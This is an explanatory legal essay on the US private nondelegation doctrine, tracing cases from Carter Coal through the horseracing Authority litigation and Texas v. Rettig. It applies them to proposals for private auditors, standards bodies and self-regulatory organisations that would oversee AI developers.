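# The private nondelegation doctrine and delegating AI oversight to private bodies

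## What the doctrine forbids and how courts test for it

The private nondelegation doctrine is a rule of United States constitutional law that allows the federal government to use private people and organisations to help it govern, but forbids it from giving them governmental power without supervising them. The doctrine is relevant to artificial intelligence because several proposals would have private auditors, private standards bodies, or government-licensed private regulators oversee AI developers.

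Suppose Congress passes a law under which a developer may not release a model until a private body has approved its safety plan. That body can now stop a company from doing something otherwise lawful, a power that only the government could have given it. A trade association that expels a member, by contrast, uses its own power, and the member can stay in business. A court will therefore ask whether the government was entitled to delegate its power to the private body, and how much control it kept.

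The public nondelegation doctrine limits what Congress can give to an agency. Only Congress may legislate, so when it leaves decisions to an agency it must supply an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy to pursue and boundaries to stay within. Courts apply this test generously. For example, an instruction to set "fair and equitable" prices passed, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). The private nondelegation doctrine concerns power that ends up outside the government, whether Congress, the President or an agency put it there. In the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers’ Research et al* (2025), Justice Kagan explained that a law breaks the public rule when it authorises an agency to legislate, and the private rule when it "allows non-governmental entities to govern". On the prevailing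 view, a law that gives a private body a regulatory role must therefore both guide the supervising agency and keep the private body under supervision, and meeting one requirement does not excuse failing the other.

The private nondelegation doctrine rests on two objections, and either can apply without the other. The first is about the separation of powers. The Constitution places federal power in three branches, and a private body belongs to none of them. The second is about due process. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, and a rule made by someone who profits from the loss of those it binds probably doesn't meet that standard. Giving regulatory power to a charity with no stake in the AI industry could violate the separation of powers without raising any problem of bias. A government-owned company could avoid the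 first objection but still violate due process by regulating its own competitors, as one such company did.

Whether the doctrine rests on the first three Articles of the Constitution or on due process matters for state AI laws. Volokh (2023) points out in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* that limits from those Articles bind only the federal government, though states may have their own versions. Due process binds every level of government, and a successful claim under it can lead to damages.

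### The coal cases

The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Price wars and strikes had wrecked the soft coal industry, and Congress passed the Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935 to stabilize it with a code governing prices and working conditions. Under the code's labour provisions, if the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's annual tonnage and the representatives of more than half the mine workers agreed on maximum hours, every producer under the code had to accept them. Minimum wages were set in much the same way within a district or group of districts. Because producers' votes were counted by tonnage rather than by company, a few big mines could outvote many small ones.

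A company could in theory stay out of the code, but the Act taxed coal at 15% of its price at the mine and gave nine-tenths of that back to code members, who therefore paid 1.5%. A company that stayed out paid the full 15% and could not sell coal to the government, or to government contractors for their federal work. Justice Sutherland wrote for the Supreme Court that accepting the code on those terms was "to surrender to force".

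Sutherland distinguished producing coal, which is private business, from regulating its production, which is a governmental function. The Act let some producers regulate others. He called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because officials are at least presumptively disinterested, whereas these were private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the firms they bound. The evidence partly supported him, since producers faced different competition in different places and had split over the code accordingly. He concluded that the clause denied due process under the Fifth Amendment. Lawyers still argue over what the case decided because its famous phrase is about delegation but its holding rests on due process.

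Chief Justice Hughes disagreed with the majority on other points but agreed on this one. He made two separate objections to the labour clause: it gave away legislative power without standards, and it let one group make rules for people who had never agreed to them. The government had argued that the private agreement was merely an "event" that triggered a duty Congress had created. Hughes replied that one could describe any private order as an event, which would leave no restriction on delegation. A statute obliging developers to do whatever a certifier demands would invite the same argument and reply. Justice Cardozo, dissenting, thought the attack on the labour clause premature and gave no opinion on it, and nobody on the Court wrote an opinion defending the clause.

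Congress tried again in 1937, without the labour provisions. Some twenty district boards of coal producers would propose minimum prices following standards in the statute, and a federal commission could approve, disapprove or modify them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected the delegation challenge in a few sentences. It reasoned that the code members "function subordinately to the Commission", which determines the prices and has "authority and surveillance" over the boards. Only Justice McReynolds dissented, because he thought the whole Act was beyond Congress's powers.

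The new Act was no less coercive than the old one. A producer outside its code faced a 19.5% tax from which members were exempt, a wider gap than before. Coal companies still did the drafting, but a federal commission now made the final decision. The comparison is imperfect because the new Act also had detailed pricing standards and did not regulate wages, but it is the best evidence for reading the doctrine as a rule about who makes the final decision. Courts draw the subordination test from it, asking whether the private body works under an agency that has authority and surveillance over it and makes the final decision.

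Private parties can sometimes hold more than an advisory role. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939) the Court upheld a scheme in which federal tobacco inspection would start at a market only if two-thirds of the growers voted for it. Volokh (2015), in *The Shadow Debate over Private Nondelegation*, calls this an "on-off switch". The growers chose whether rules written by the government would apply.

### Is the body private at all?

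The private nondelegation doctrine does not apply to a body that is part of the government, and the label in the statute does not settle whether it is. The usual starting point is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), a free speech case. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had refused to display Michael Lebron's political advertisement in New York's Penn Station. Congress had declared that Amtrak was not a government agency, but the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government for First Amendment purposes. It did so because the government had created Amtrak by special law, to further governmental objectives, and had kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. At the time, the President appointed six of the nine.

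Another dispute involving Amtrak concerned power over other companies. Amtrak runs trains on track belonging to freight railroads, and by law its passenger trains normally go first. A 2008 statute told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration, a government agency, to write performance measures together. According to Volokh's 2015 article, these included a route's average speed, the share of trains reaching their final station on time, and punctuality at each station along the way. If trains fell short for two quarters in a row, another agency, the Surface Transportation Board, could investigate, and could award damages if a freight railroad had failed to give way. Railroads also had to write the measures into their contracts with Amtrak where practicable. If Amtrak and the Administration could not agree on a measure, they could ask the Board to appoint an arbitrator, whose decision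 would bind both.

The freight railroads' trade association sued, and in 2013 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that Amtrak was private and that no intelligible principle could save a grant of regulatory power to a private company. All nine Supreme Court justices voted to vacate that judgment in 2015, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads*. The Court held that Amtrak was governmental for this purpose because the political branches had created it, controlled its board, defined its mission and in practice set its budget. The Court considered more factors than it had in *Lebron*, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have since begun weighing an entity's whole relationship with the government. A private AI auditor that has its own directors and sells its services to developers would have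 trouble qualifying as governmental under either version of the test.

The scheme still failed when the case returned to the lower court. The freight railroads conceded that Amtrak was governmental and asked whether an entity may make law while it has, in the words of the D.C. Circuit (2016), "skin in the game". The court held that due process forbids an economically self-interested actor to regulate its competitors, even if that actor is part of the government. It also held that the Board's power to appoint the arbitrator violated the Appointments Clause, the constitutional provision on who may appoint federal officers. Nielson, on the law blog Notice & Comment, remarked that the court was applying nondelegation logic under a due process label, which seems right.

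In the last round of the litigation, in 2018, the D.C. Circuit remedied the violation by striking out the arbitration clause and leaving the rest of the statute standing. The court explained that without an arbitrator, no measure can take effect unless a neutral federal agency consents (opinion reprinted in the Association of American Railroads' 2019 petition to the Supreme Court). Amtrak kept its profit motive and its role in drafting the measures, which it wrote as the agency's equal, not as its subordinate in the *Adkins* sense. At least one appeals court thus thought a neutral agency's veto was enough to resolve the due process objection.

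### Approval, "regardless of how freely given"

In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court considered how much real control an agency must have. The case concerned a charge on American phone bills. Telecommunications carriers must pay into a Universal Service Fund, which subsidises service for rural areas, poorer households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the charge. Since 1998 it has used the Universal Service Administrative Company, a private non-profit owned by an association of carriers, to run the Fund.

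Each quarter the charge depends on one fraction, the contribution factor:

contribution factor = the Fund's projected expenses ÷ the carriers' projected revenue

For the first quarter of 2022 the factor was 25.2%. The Fund expected to need $25.20 for every $100 that contributing carriers expected to earn, so a carrier projecting $100 million in revenue owed $25.2 million. Carriers may pass the cost on to customers. By the spring of 2025 the factor was nearly 37%, partly because the subsidies had grown and partly because the revenue used to fund them, from services such as long-distance calls, had shrunk. Whoever controls the two projections therefore influences a very large sum of money. The challengers, who were the non-profit Consumers' Research, a carrier and several consumers, argued that the private company controlled the projections.

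The majority described the quarterly process in detail. The company adds up the revenue figures that carriers report on FCC forms. Projecting costs takes more work, but FCC rules determine who is eligible for a subsidy, supply formulas for the amounts and cap some of the spending, and the company must ask the FCC whenever a rule is unclear. The company submits its cost projections at least 60 days before the quarter starts and its revenue projections at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews the projections, revises them if it sees fit, then calculates and publishes the factor. It can still make changes for 14 days, after which the factor is "deemed approved" under the regulations.

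Consumers' Research relied on those last two words to argue that a private projection could become law through official silence. Kagan answered that by then the FCC has already approved the projections and issued the factor itself, so when the 14 days end it loses only a second chance to revise. Consumers' Research also argued that the FCC rubber-stamps whatever it receives. Under the Court's test, what matters is whether the private recommendation needs the agency's approval to take effect, "regardless of how freely given". Kagan added that a low rate of revision is hard to interpret. It might mean that nobody at the FCC is paying attention, or that the task leaves little to disagree about. Former commissioners had also told the Court that the company shares its figures informally beforehand, so disagreements are argued out in private.

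The Supreme Court upheld the scheme 6–3. It also relied on wider signs of control: the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, forbids it to make policy, and hears appeals from its actions de novo, without deferring to the company. The Court did not settle how many of these are necessary. The "say-so" sentence seems to imply that a formal power of approval is enough. But the company was doing calculations and cost estimates under detailed rules, and a body that decided how safe an AI model must be would have far more room for judgment. An agency that approved such decisions without reading them could cite the sentence in its defence, but its opponents would cite the pages about how little the company had to decide.

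The sentence is also limited to recommendations, which have no effect until an agency acts. It does not address private decisions that bind immediately and that the agency reviews afterwards. Two appeals courts have since disagreed about such decisions in cases on private enforcement in horseracing.

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court whose judgment was under review, had suspected that Congress gave the FCC too much power and that the FCC gave the company too much. Without deciding either point, it held that the combination was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court majority rejected this because the two doctrines "do not operate on the same axis", so two lawful delegations do not add up to an unlawful one. Justice Gorsuch's dissent, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined, argued under the public doctrine that Congress had handed an agency the power to tax. He did not reach the private question,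 but he noted that people with a financial stake in the subsidies fill most of the company's board. He also noted that nobody had litigated whether this violates due process, so a challenge on that ground remains available.

### Is there a separate doctrine?

*Consumers' Research* treats the private nondelegation doctrine as settled law, but there is a serious argument that no such thing exists. Volokh's version begins by sorting limits on delegation according to what is supposed to be wrong:

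- A giver-based limit asks whether Congress may part with the power. The intelligible principle test is the main one.
- A recipient-based limit asks whether this person may hold it. The Appointments Clause, for instance, requires that anyone with significant and continuing federal authority receive a proper appointment.
- An application-based limit asks whether the use of the power will be unjust, as when the decision-maker has money riding on the result.

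None of these, in Volokh's account, depends on whether the delegate is private. Congress can give a private delegate an intelligible principle just as it gives one to an agency, and the Supreme Court has upheld private delegations at least four times and has never struck one down under Article I. Volokh treats *Carter Coal* as an ordinary bias case, in which coal companies may not regulate their rivals for the same reason that public judges may not profit from the fines they impose. Private bodies may well fail these tests more often than public ones, but that would be because of how people set them up. A flat ban on private delegation would threaten arrangements that few people object to, such as ministers officiating at weddings.

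Justice Jackson took up the argument in 2025. She joined the majority in full but wrote separately to doubt that the private doctrine is "viable and independent". She found nothing in the constitutional text to support a blanket rule against private delegations, cited Volokh's article, and urged the Court to be cautious before considering such claims again. No other justice joined her opinion, and none of the parties had addressed the issue.

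More judges have endorsed the opposing view. In the 2015 Amtrak case, Justices Alito and Thomas wrote separately to say, in Volokh's summary, that private parties can never wield federal regulatory authority. The argument is that the Constitution vests legislative, executive and judicial power in the bodies that Articles I, II and III describe, and private parties are not among them. In 2022 Alito, joined by Thomas and Gorsuch, said that the Court needed to clarify the doctrine in a future case. Volokh replies that the argument proves less than it seems to, because a properly appointed delegate falls within Article II.

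Mishra offers a different foundation in *An Executive-Power Non-Delegation Doctrine for the Private Administration of Federal Law*. The Constitution gives the executive power to the President, who must take care that the laws are faithfully executed. On this view, a court should ask whether the task involves executive power and, if it does, whether the private body is a proper subordinate of the President. Presidential control need not be total. Strong oversight of one kind can make up for weak oversight of another, provided the President stays accountable for how the law is carried out. This approach improves on the appeal to vesting alone because it explains why subordination should matter. It also covers delegations made by the executive branch itself, such as the FCC's choice of its administrator.

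The choice of theory affects how a defect in a private AI regulator could be cured. A regulator with a clear statutory standard, a properly appointed head and no financial interest in the outcome might satisfy all three of Volokh's limits without an agency approving its decisions. Under the majority's test in *Consumers' Research*, it would still need that approval. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because Volokh concedes that a corporation or association cannot be an officer of the United States. An incorporated regulator with lasting and significant federal powers would therefore still have an Appointments Clause problem.

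## Private bodies that write and enforce rules: horseracing and securities

The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree about how closely an agency must supervise a private body that punishes people. Both were ruling on the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020. Before the Act, thirty-eight states had their own systems for regulating horseracing, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Oklahoma v. United States* (2025). Congress wanted national rules on doping and track safety for thoroughbreds, and it chose a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority ("the Authority"), to write and enforce them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which mostly deals with consumer protection and competition, oversees the Authority.

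The Authority is a much closer model for a private AI regulator than the company in *Consumers' Research*, which mostly did calculations. The Authority's board has five members from outside the horse industry and four from inside it, and the government appoints none of them. Industry fees fund it. Owners, trainers and jockeys must register with the Authority and agree to obey its rules before they can take part in the races it covers.

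### From a proposed rule to a penalty

To ban a drug, the Authority drafts a rule and sends it to the FTC, which publishes the draft for public comment and then has 60 days to approve or reject it. The FTC must approve a rule that is "consistent" with the Act and with the rules it has already approved. No rule takes effect without that approval. Since the end of 2022, the FTC has also been able to rewrite or repeal the Authority's rules.

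A second private body enforces the ban. The Act requires the Authority to contract out its anti-doping work, and the contractor, Drug Free Sport International, does it under the name Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit. The unit investigates, brings charges and decides guilt, and its decisions count as the Authority's own. The Act also empowers the Authority to subpoena people to testify or hand over records.

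Anyone who receives a penalty can ask an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases within an agency, to review it de novo. The FTC's commissioners can then review the judge's decision, also de novo, and can take new evidence. The penalty applies during review unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

*National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026), the Fifth Circuit's latest ruling on the Act, describes a veterinarian who went through most of these stages. Two weeks after a ban on a substance took effect, he still had two buckets of it in his trailer, which private investigators found in a search. The Authority conceded that he had bought the substance long before the ban, had forgotten about it and had not tried to use it on a horse. He received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban from practice, and the administrative law judge upheld the penalty.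 The veterinarian then asked the commissioners to review it, but they refused, so the last stage of review is not guaranteed.

### Rulemaking: a defect that Congress repaired

Under the original Act, the FTC could check a proposed rule only for consistency and could not reject it for being bad policy. When the Authority proposed rules on which horseshoes were allowed in races, the FTC told commenters who objected that it had no power to question the Authority's views. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that this limited review put the private body above the agency, and it declared the Act unconstitutional on its face.

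Congress amended the Act later that year. The FTC may now "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules as it finds necessary or appropriate to further the Act's purposes. Congress took the wording almost directly from the Maloney Act, which governs self-regulation in the securities industry. Both appeals courts accept that the amendment fixed the rulemaking problem, because the FTC now has the final say over the rules' content.

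The challengers replied that the Authority still writes the first draft and that the FTC must still approve any proposal that passes consistency review. Duncan answered that private drafting was never the defect. Consistency review has also become stricter, because a proposal must now be consistent with rules that the FTC is free to change.

Another objection was that the FTC might have to approve a rule it disliked and then spend months replacing it, while the industry had to obey the original. The Sixth Circuit pointed out that the 60 days run from publication and that the Act sets no deadline for publishing, so the FTC can delay publishing a proposal until its own version is ready. The FTC could also adopt a general rule delaying the effective date of all new rules.

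Texas, which had joined the challengers, pointed out that the FTC neither appoints the Authority's board nor approves its budget, whereas the FCC does both for the company in *Consumers' Research*. The Fifth Circuit thought final control over the content of the rules mattered far more. On this reading, an agency does not need those two powers to supervise a private rule-writer.

### Enforcement: is review afterwards enough?

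On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit declared the Act's enforcement provisions unconstitutional on their face. Duncan reasoned that investigating, searching, charging, fining and suing are all exercises of executive power, so the agency must control each of them, not only the final penalty. The Act gives the FTC no say over whether the Authority opens an investigation, searches a barn or brings a charge. Even if the FTC later cancels the fine, the owner has already gone through the investigation, any search and the charge.

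Settlements make this worse, because a case can end before any official has ruled on it. In one case Duncan describes, three private investigators went to a woman's home to serve notice of an alleged doping violation. They questioned her in a small room and searched her barn and her mother's car. She received a $55,000 fine and a 48-month ban from racing. She appealed but then settled with the Authority, and the FTC case ended.

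The Act also lets the Authority sue for an injunction against someone who has broken the rules or is about to. It gives the FTC no role in the suit, either before filing or afterward. The FTC's power to review penalties does not apply because an injunction is not a penalty.

Duncan draws a comparison with a city that lets a group of private car enthusiasts use their own radar guns, pull drivers over and ticket them. The police department reviews the fines, and then the mayor does. Duncan thinks anyone would say that the enthusiasts are enforcing the speeding laws. That seems right for a group that stops cars, but it would be much less obvious if the enthusiasts only filmed traffic and sent the police their footage.

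The government's main example is of the milder kind. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, August 2026) imagines the Authority enforcing its limit on how often a jockey may strike a horse with a riding crop. The Authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty. An administrative law judge or the FTC can then watch the same video and make a fresh decision. The government argues that the Authority has, in practical effect, only made a recommendation.

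One such example may be enough, because the challengers chose to bring a facial challenge, which succeeds only if the law is invalid in all its applications. An as-applied challenge attacks one use of a law. The Sixth Circuit relied heavily on this distinction when it upheld the enforcement provisions on 17 December 2025. It said that plenty of penalties will involve no real investigation and no subpoena, and that someone who suffers an abusive search can sue over that search.

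The riding-crop example has a weakness, though, because the Authority's penalties, unlike a recommendation, apply at once unless an official suspends them. The Sixth Circuit wrote of the FTC reviewing a "proposed" sanction before it takes effect, but that describes only the cases in which the judge or the FTC grants a stay. Those cases might still defeat a facial challenge. The Fifth Circuit answers that the challengers object to where the Act puts the power, not to how the Authority uses it, so the defect is present every time. The Sixth Circuit accepts that some structural defects work like this. For instance, an improperly appointed officer can never validly act. But it doesn't think the Authority is always unsupervised.

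The Fifth Circuit also noted that the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings on 3 June 2026. Duncan used this figure to show that horse owners faced a credible threat of enforcement and could therefore sue. The figure is good evidence of that threat but weaker evidence of how the Authority behaves, because it does not show how many rulings involved a search or how many the FTC looked at.

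### Could the FTC fix the problem by rule?

The Authority's rules also cover investigations, subpoenas, access to premises, hearings and penalties, so the FTC must approve those rules too and can rewrite them. Sauer and colleagues treat this as advance control that supplements the later review. The Sixth Circuit thought the FTC could use this power to make the Authority provide accused people with free lawyers, to end a particular investigation, or to require permission before any enforcement action. In the court's view, the power is enough to defeat a facial challenge whether or not the FTC uses it.

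The Fifth Circuit accepts that the FTC can regulate how the Authority investigates, but not that it can take over the decision to investigate or sue, because Congress gave that decision to the Authority by statute and an agency cannot amend a statute. Duncan noted that for deceptive practices in selling horses, the Act lets the Authority only "recommend" FTC action, so Congress evidently knew how to write a consent requirement and left it out everywhere else. The Sixth Circuit explained the difference on the ground that deceptive selling is ordinary FTC business, so the agency needed no help with it. It added that the Act does not give the Authority exclusive enforcement power, and that courts should read an ambiguous statute in the way that keeps it constitutional.

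Oklahoma also relied on *Whitman*, a 2001 case in which the Supreme Court said that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by choosing to interpret its own powers narrowly. The Sixth Circuit replied that *Whitman* is about statutes with no intelligible principle, where the agency would be supplying what Congress had left out. Here, it reasoned, Congress supplied the control itself in the 2022 amendment, and the FTC would only be using it. This is a good reply if the power to modify "the rules of the Authority" extends to powers the Authority gets directly from the Act. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree about whether it does, and the Fifth Circuit has the stronger argument on lawsuits, because the Act plainly says that the Authority may sue.

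On 19 December 2025, two days after the Sixth Circuit's decision, the FTC approved a rule, proposed by the Authority, that requires the Authority to get the FTC's consent before issuing a subpoena or filing a civil suit. The Sixth Circuit had called the proposal a "proof of concept" and had declined to rule on the power to sue, partly because the change might make the question moot. The government now argues that the challengers' fears are speculative, citing the rule and the fact that the Authority has never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction.

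The Fifth Circuit's ruling came six months later and still discussed advance consent as something the FTC might require. The court held that requiring consent to a suit would change the division of powers that Congress enacted. By that reasoning, the rule would be useless as a defence and probably unlawful. Oklahoma likewise argues that FTC control over investigations would "rewrite" the Act. Even if the rule is valid, it covers two powers that the Authority had never used. The searches and fines in the cases that troubled the Fifth Circuit involved neither power.

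### The petitions at the Supreme Court

Three appeals courts had ruled on the amended Act by the end of 2024. The Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement provisions, while the Sixth and Eighth upheld them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court vacated all three judgments and told the courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits then reached the same results as before, so they still disagree. The Eighth Circuit, whose panel had been split the first time, had not ruled again by 11 June 2026, and in late August the government still counted only the other two as having ruled since the remands.

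On 15 May 2026, Oklahoma and its fellow challengers asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision (*Oklahoma v. United States*, No. 25-1325). The Authority and the government asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's decision in August (Nos. 26-199 and 26-201). All three petitions were pending when the government filed its brief in Oklahoma's case at the end of that month. In it, Sauer and colleagues urged the Court to take the two Fifth Circuit petitions and hold Oklahoma's until it had decided them. They argued that the Fifth Circuit is the only court to have struck down the enforcement provisions, and that Oklahoma also wants to reopen the rulemaking question, on which the lower courts agree.

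### Interested directors and unappointed ones

The horse owners also argued that the Act violates due process by letting people in the industry regulate their competitors, as in *Carter Coal*. The Fifth Circuit rejected this claim because of the Act's conflict-of-interest rules. People cannot sit on the board or serve as independent committee members if they have a financial interest in covered horses, sell goods or services for such horses, are officials of industry bodies, or are immediate family of anyone in these groups. The challengers could still have won by showing that particular members had a financial conflict, but at trial they offered only the members' biographies, which suggested at most that a few were less independent of the industry than the Act requires.

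A Texas racetrack company, Gulf Coast Racing, argued instead that the directors are federal officers who were never properly appointed. The Fifth Circuit applied the *Lebron* test and held that the Authority is private. Its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the Act, and the government chooses none of its directors. Duncan also held that the Authority was not created to further governmental objectives, but this is harder to accept because the Act followed so soon.

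Gulf Coast objected that on this view Congress could hand all executive power to a private corporation and escape the Appointments Clause. Duncan answered that the private nondelegation doctrine exists to stop that. The horse owners and Texas had recognized that the two claims conflict, since the nondelegation claim requires the Authority to be private and the Appointments Clause claim requires it to be governmental. On 3 December 2026, Berry (2026) disputed this in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, arguing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that directors of a private body with government power need the same appointment as federal officers. If the Supreme Court agreed, closer supervision by the FTC might not be enough to save the Authority.

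### The securities model

Congress modelled the Act on the securities industry, where self-regulatory organisations make and enforce rules for their own members under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms, is one of them. Rulemaking now works in much the same way in both industries. Duncan found large differences in enforcement:

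| Power | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and rewrite rules | Yes | Yes, since 2022 |
| Review penalties de novo | Yes | Yes |
| Investigate and issue subpoenas itself | Yes | No |
| Sue violators | Yes, and FINRA cannot | No, only the Authority can |
| End the private body's enforcement role | Yes | No |
| Remove its directors | Yes, for cause | No |

The SEC can therefore do FINRA's job itself if FINRA does it badly, whereas the FTC would have to persuade the Authority to change its rules. The Sixth Circuit gives these differences little weight. It stresses that federal courts have upheld securities self-regulation "in case after case", because the SEC controls both the rules and their enforcement. Duncan finds that none of those cases considered a nondelegation challenge to enforcement, and he expressly leaves open whether FINRA's own arrangement is constitutional.

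In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that, even within the securities model, the private nondelegation doctrine barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm without prior SEC review. FINRA had tried to expel the firm, Alpine, through a fast procedure that would have let the expulsion take effect before the SEC could review it. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business, so a later ruling in its favour would have come too late to save it.

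Both sides in the horseracing dispute can cite *Alpine*. It supports the Fifth Circuit's point that review can come too late. But Alpine was contesting its own expulsion, and the Sixth Circuit took the case as proof that as-applied challenges work. The Sixth Circuit said that a company can sue if the Authority ever forces it to shut down before the FTC can review the decision.

### What an AI self-regulatory organisation could copy

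An AI self-regulatory organisation could copy either industry's rulemaking procedure. For example, it might draft standards for testing models before release, as long as an agency had to approve them and could rewrite them for its own policy reasons. Conflict-of-interest rules like those in the Horseracing Act would also help, but they may be harder to satisfy in AI because many people who understand the technology hold shares in the companies that build it.

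For enforcement, the SEC's powers are the safer model. The statute itself should let the agency investigate, issue subpoenas, take over a case and withdraw the private body's recognition. If the agency has to add these powers later by regulation, it could face the same argument the FTC now faces in the Fifth Circuit. Penalties should be suspended automatically while the agency reviews them. Settlements should require the agency's approval, because otherwise a developer could give in before any official had seen the case.

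The body should not have the Authority's power to sue on its own initiative. If Congress wants to allow private lawsuits, the False Claims Act is a better model. It lets private people sue those who defraud the government, but the government can take over the suit, veto a settlement or have the case dismissed. Duncan relied on those powers to distinguish such suits from the Authority's.

The private body also should not be able to order a developer to withdraw a model before the agency has reviewed the order. Withdrawal could damage a company with one main product as much as expulsion would have damaged Alpine. But a dangerous model might stay in use during the review. Congress could deal with this by giving the agency an emergency power to suspend a model on the private body's recommendation.

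## Private standards and private certifiers: technical codes, aircraft approval and the EU system

A private body can shape the law without punishing anyone if the government adopts the technical standards it writes. Governments usually do this through incorporation by reference, which means citing a privately written standard in a law or regulation to give it legal force. For example, a city can require electricians to follow the National Electrical Code without reprinting its hundreds of pages. In *Texas v. Rettig*, Judge Haynes (2021) repeated a D.C. Circuit count of more than 1,200 private standards that federal agencies had adopted this way.

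### Fixed editions and open-ended ones

Suppose a regulation requires AI developers to test their models under the 2026 edition of a private standard. Officials have had a chance to read that edition, and the public has had a chance to object to it. If the private body publishes a stricter edition in 2028, developers' legal duties stay the same until the agency amends its regulation.

If the regulation instead requires compliance with the standard "as amended from time to time", the duties change whenever the private committee votes to amend it, and nobody in government has to read the new text. The private body can then make new law by itself for as long as the reference stands, whereas an agency that adopts a fixed edition has chosen to enact that text.

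Federal agencies that incorporate private standards into their rules are supposed to use fixed editions. The Office of the Federal Register approves these incorporations, and under its regulations an approval covers one edition and excludes later revisions. The drawback is that editions go out of date, and a standard for testing AI models could do so within months.

### Actuaries and Medicaid

*Rettig* is the main appeals court decision on an open-ended reference. It concerned Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that the federal and state governments fund together. Many states pay private insurers a monthly sum for each patient, and the federal government reimburses part of the cost if the sums are "actuarially sound". In 2002 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule requiring an actuary to certify that the sums met this test. The actuary had to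 meet the qualification standards of the American Academy of Actuaries and follow the practice standards of the Actuarial Standards Board, both private bodies. The rule did not specify an edition of either set of standards.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 then imposed an annual fee on health insurers but exempted government entities. In 2015 the Board published a standard under which sound rates must cover an insurer's taxes and fees. States that used private insurers therefore had to pay them enough to cover the fee, even though the states themselves were exempt from it. Texas and five other states sued. A district court agreed that HHS had given legislative power to private actuaries, and it awarded the states more than $479 million.

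The Fifth Circuit panel reversed the ruling on delegation and threw out the award. Haynes reasoned mainly that HHS had delegated nothing. In her view, an agency may make its approval conditional on an outsider's decision if the two are reasonably connected, and actuaries plainly know about actuarial soundness. She added that HHS could have copied the Board's standards into its own regulations and reached the same result.

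Haynes added that any delegation would have been lawful anyway, because HHS kept the final say. Its actuaries check the data, assumptions and methods behind each certified rate, and another office then reviews the contract before approving it. A state that disliked the Board's standards could petition HHS to change the rule. Shinn's *Tulane Law Review* note, *Texas v. Rettig*, defends the decision as an application of long-standing principles.

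In the Fifth Circuit's *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), an order issued that April, the court refused by eleven votes to five to rehear the case. Judge Ho wrote a dissent, and one of the four judges who joined it was Duncan, who later wrote the horseracing opinions. Ho had three main objections:

- Congress had never authorised HHS to pass this power on. In *Adkins*, by contrast, Congress itself had given the coal boards their role.
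- HHS did not review the Board's standards. If it disliked a new one, it could only amend or repeal its own rule. Ho pointed out that an agency can always do that, so if it counted as supervision, no delegation by an agency would ever be unlawful.
- HHS saw only the rates that actuaries had certified. If an actuary refused, the federal review never began, so private actuaries acted as "veto-gates".

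The panel had warned that a ruling for the states would endanger more than a thousand regulations. Ho answered that those regulations mostly adopt fixed, existing standards, which he considered "completely legitimate". He cited, as an example, a statute that requires the Secretary of Energy to decide whether to adopt each revision. So even the judges most hostile to the HHS rule would let an agency adopt a private AI standard if the agency itself chose the edition.

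Ho's argument about the standards is stronger than the panel's. The panel wrote that HHS had "reviewed and accepted" them, but it cited the 2002 rulemaking, which came before the 2015 standard was written. HHS did tell states in 2015 guidance to follow the new standard, so it evidently approved of it. The panel also thought that sound rates had always had to cover taxes, which would mean that the Board had changed nothing. That may well be right about this standard, but it wouldn't justify a reference that let the Board change the rules later.

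The panel's case is stronger on certification. Under *Consumers' Research*, a private recommendation is lawful if it needs an agency's approval to take effect. A certified rate needs that approval, but a refusal to certify takes effect without it. A state could presumably look for another actuary, though every qualified actuary must follow the same standards.

In March 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear the states' case, *Texas v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*. Alito (2022) agreed "reluctantly" in a statement that Justices Thomas and Gorsuch joined. He thought a private group had made what was essentially a legislative decision, which cost the states hundreds of millions of dollars. But Congress had repealed the fee in 2020, and the states might have sued too late to challenge the 2002 rule. Alito wanted the Court to take a suitable later case if the Board's decisions had any future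 effect. The panel's decision is still the law in the Fifth Circuit, though three justices have expressed doubts about it.

### AI laws that reward following a framework

State AI laws have also used open-ended references, but to create a safe harbour, a legal benefit for those who meet a stated standard. The better-known example, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), gave a company sued by the attorney general a defence if it had found and cured its own violation and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The company could comply with both the "latest version" of the AI Risk Management Framework and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, with another recognised framework at least as strict as the statute, or with a framework the attorney general had designated.

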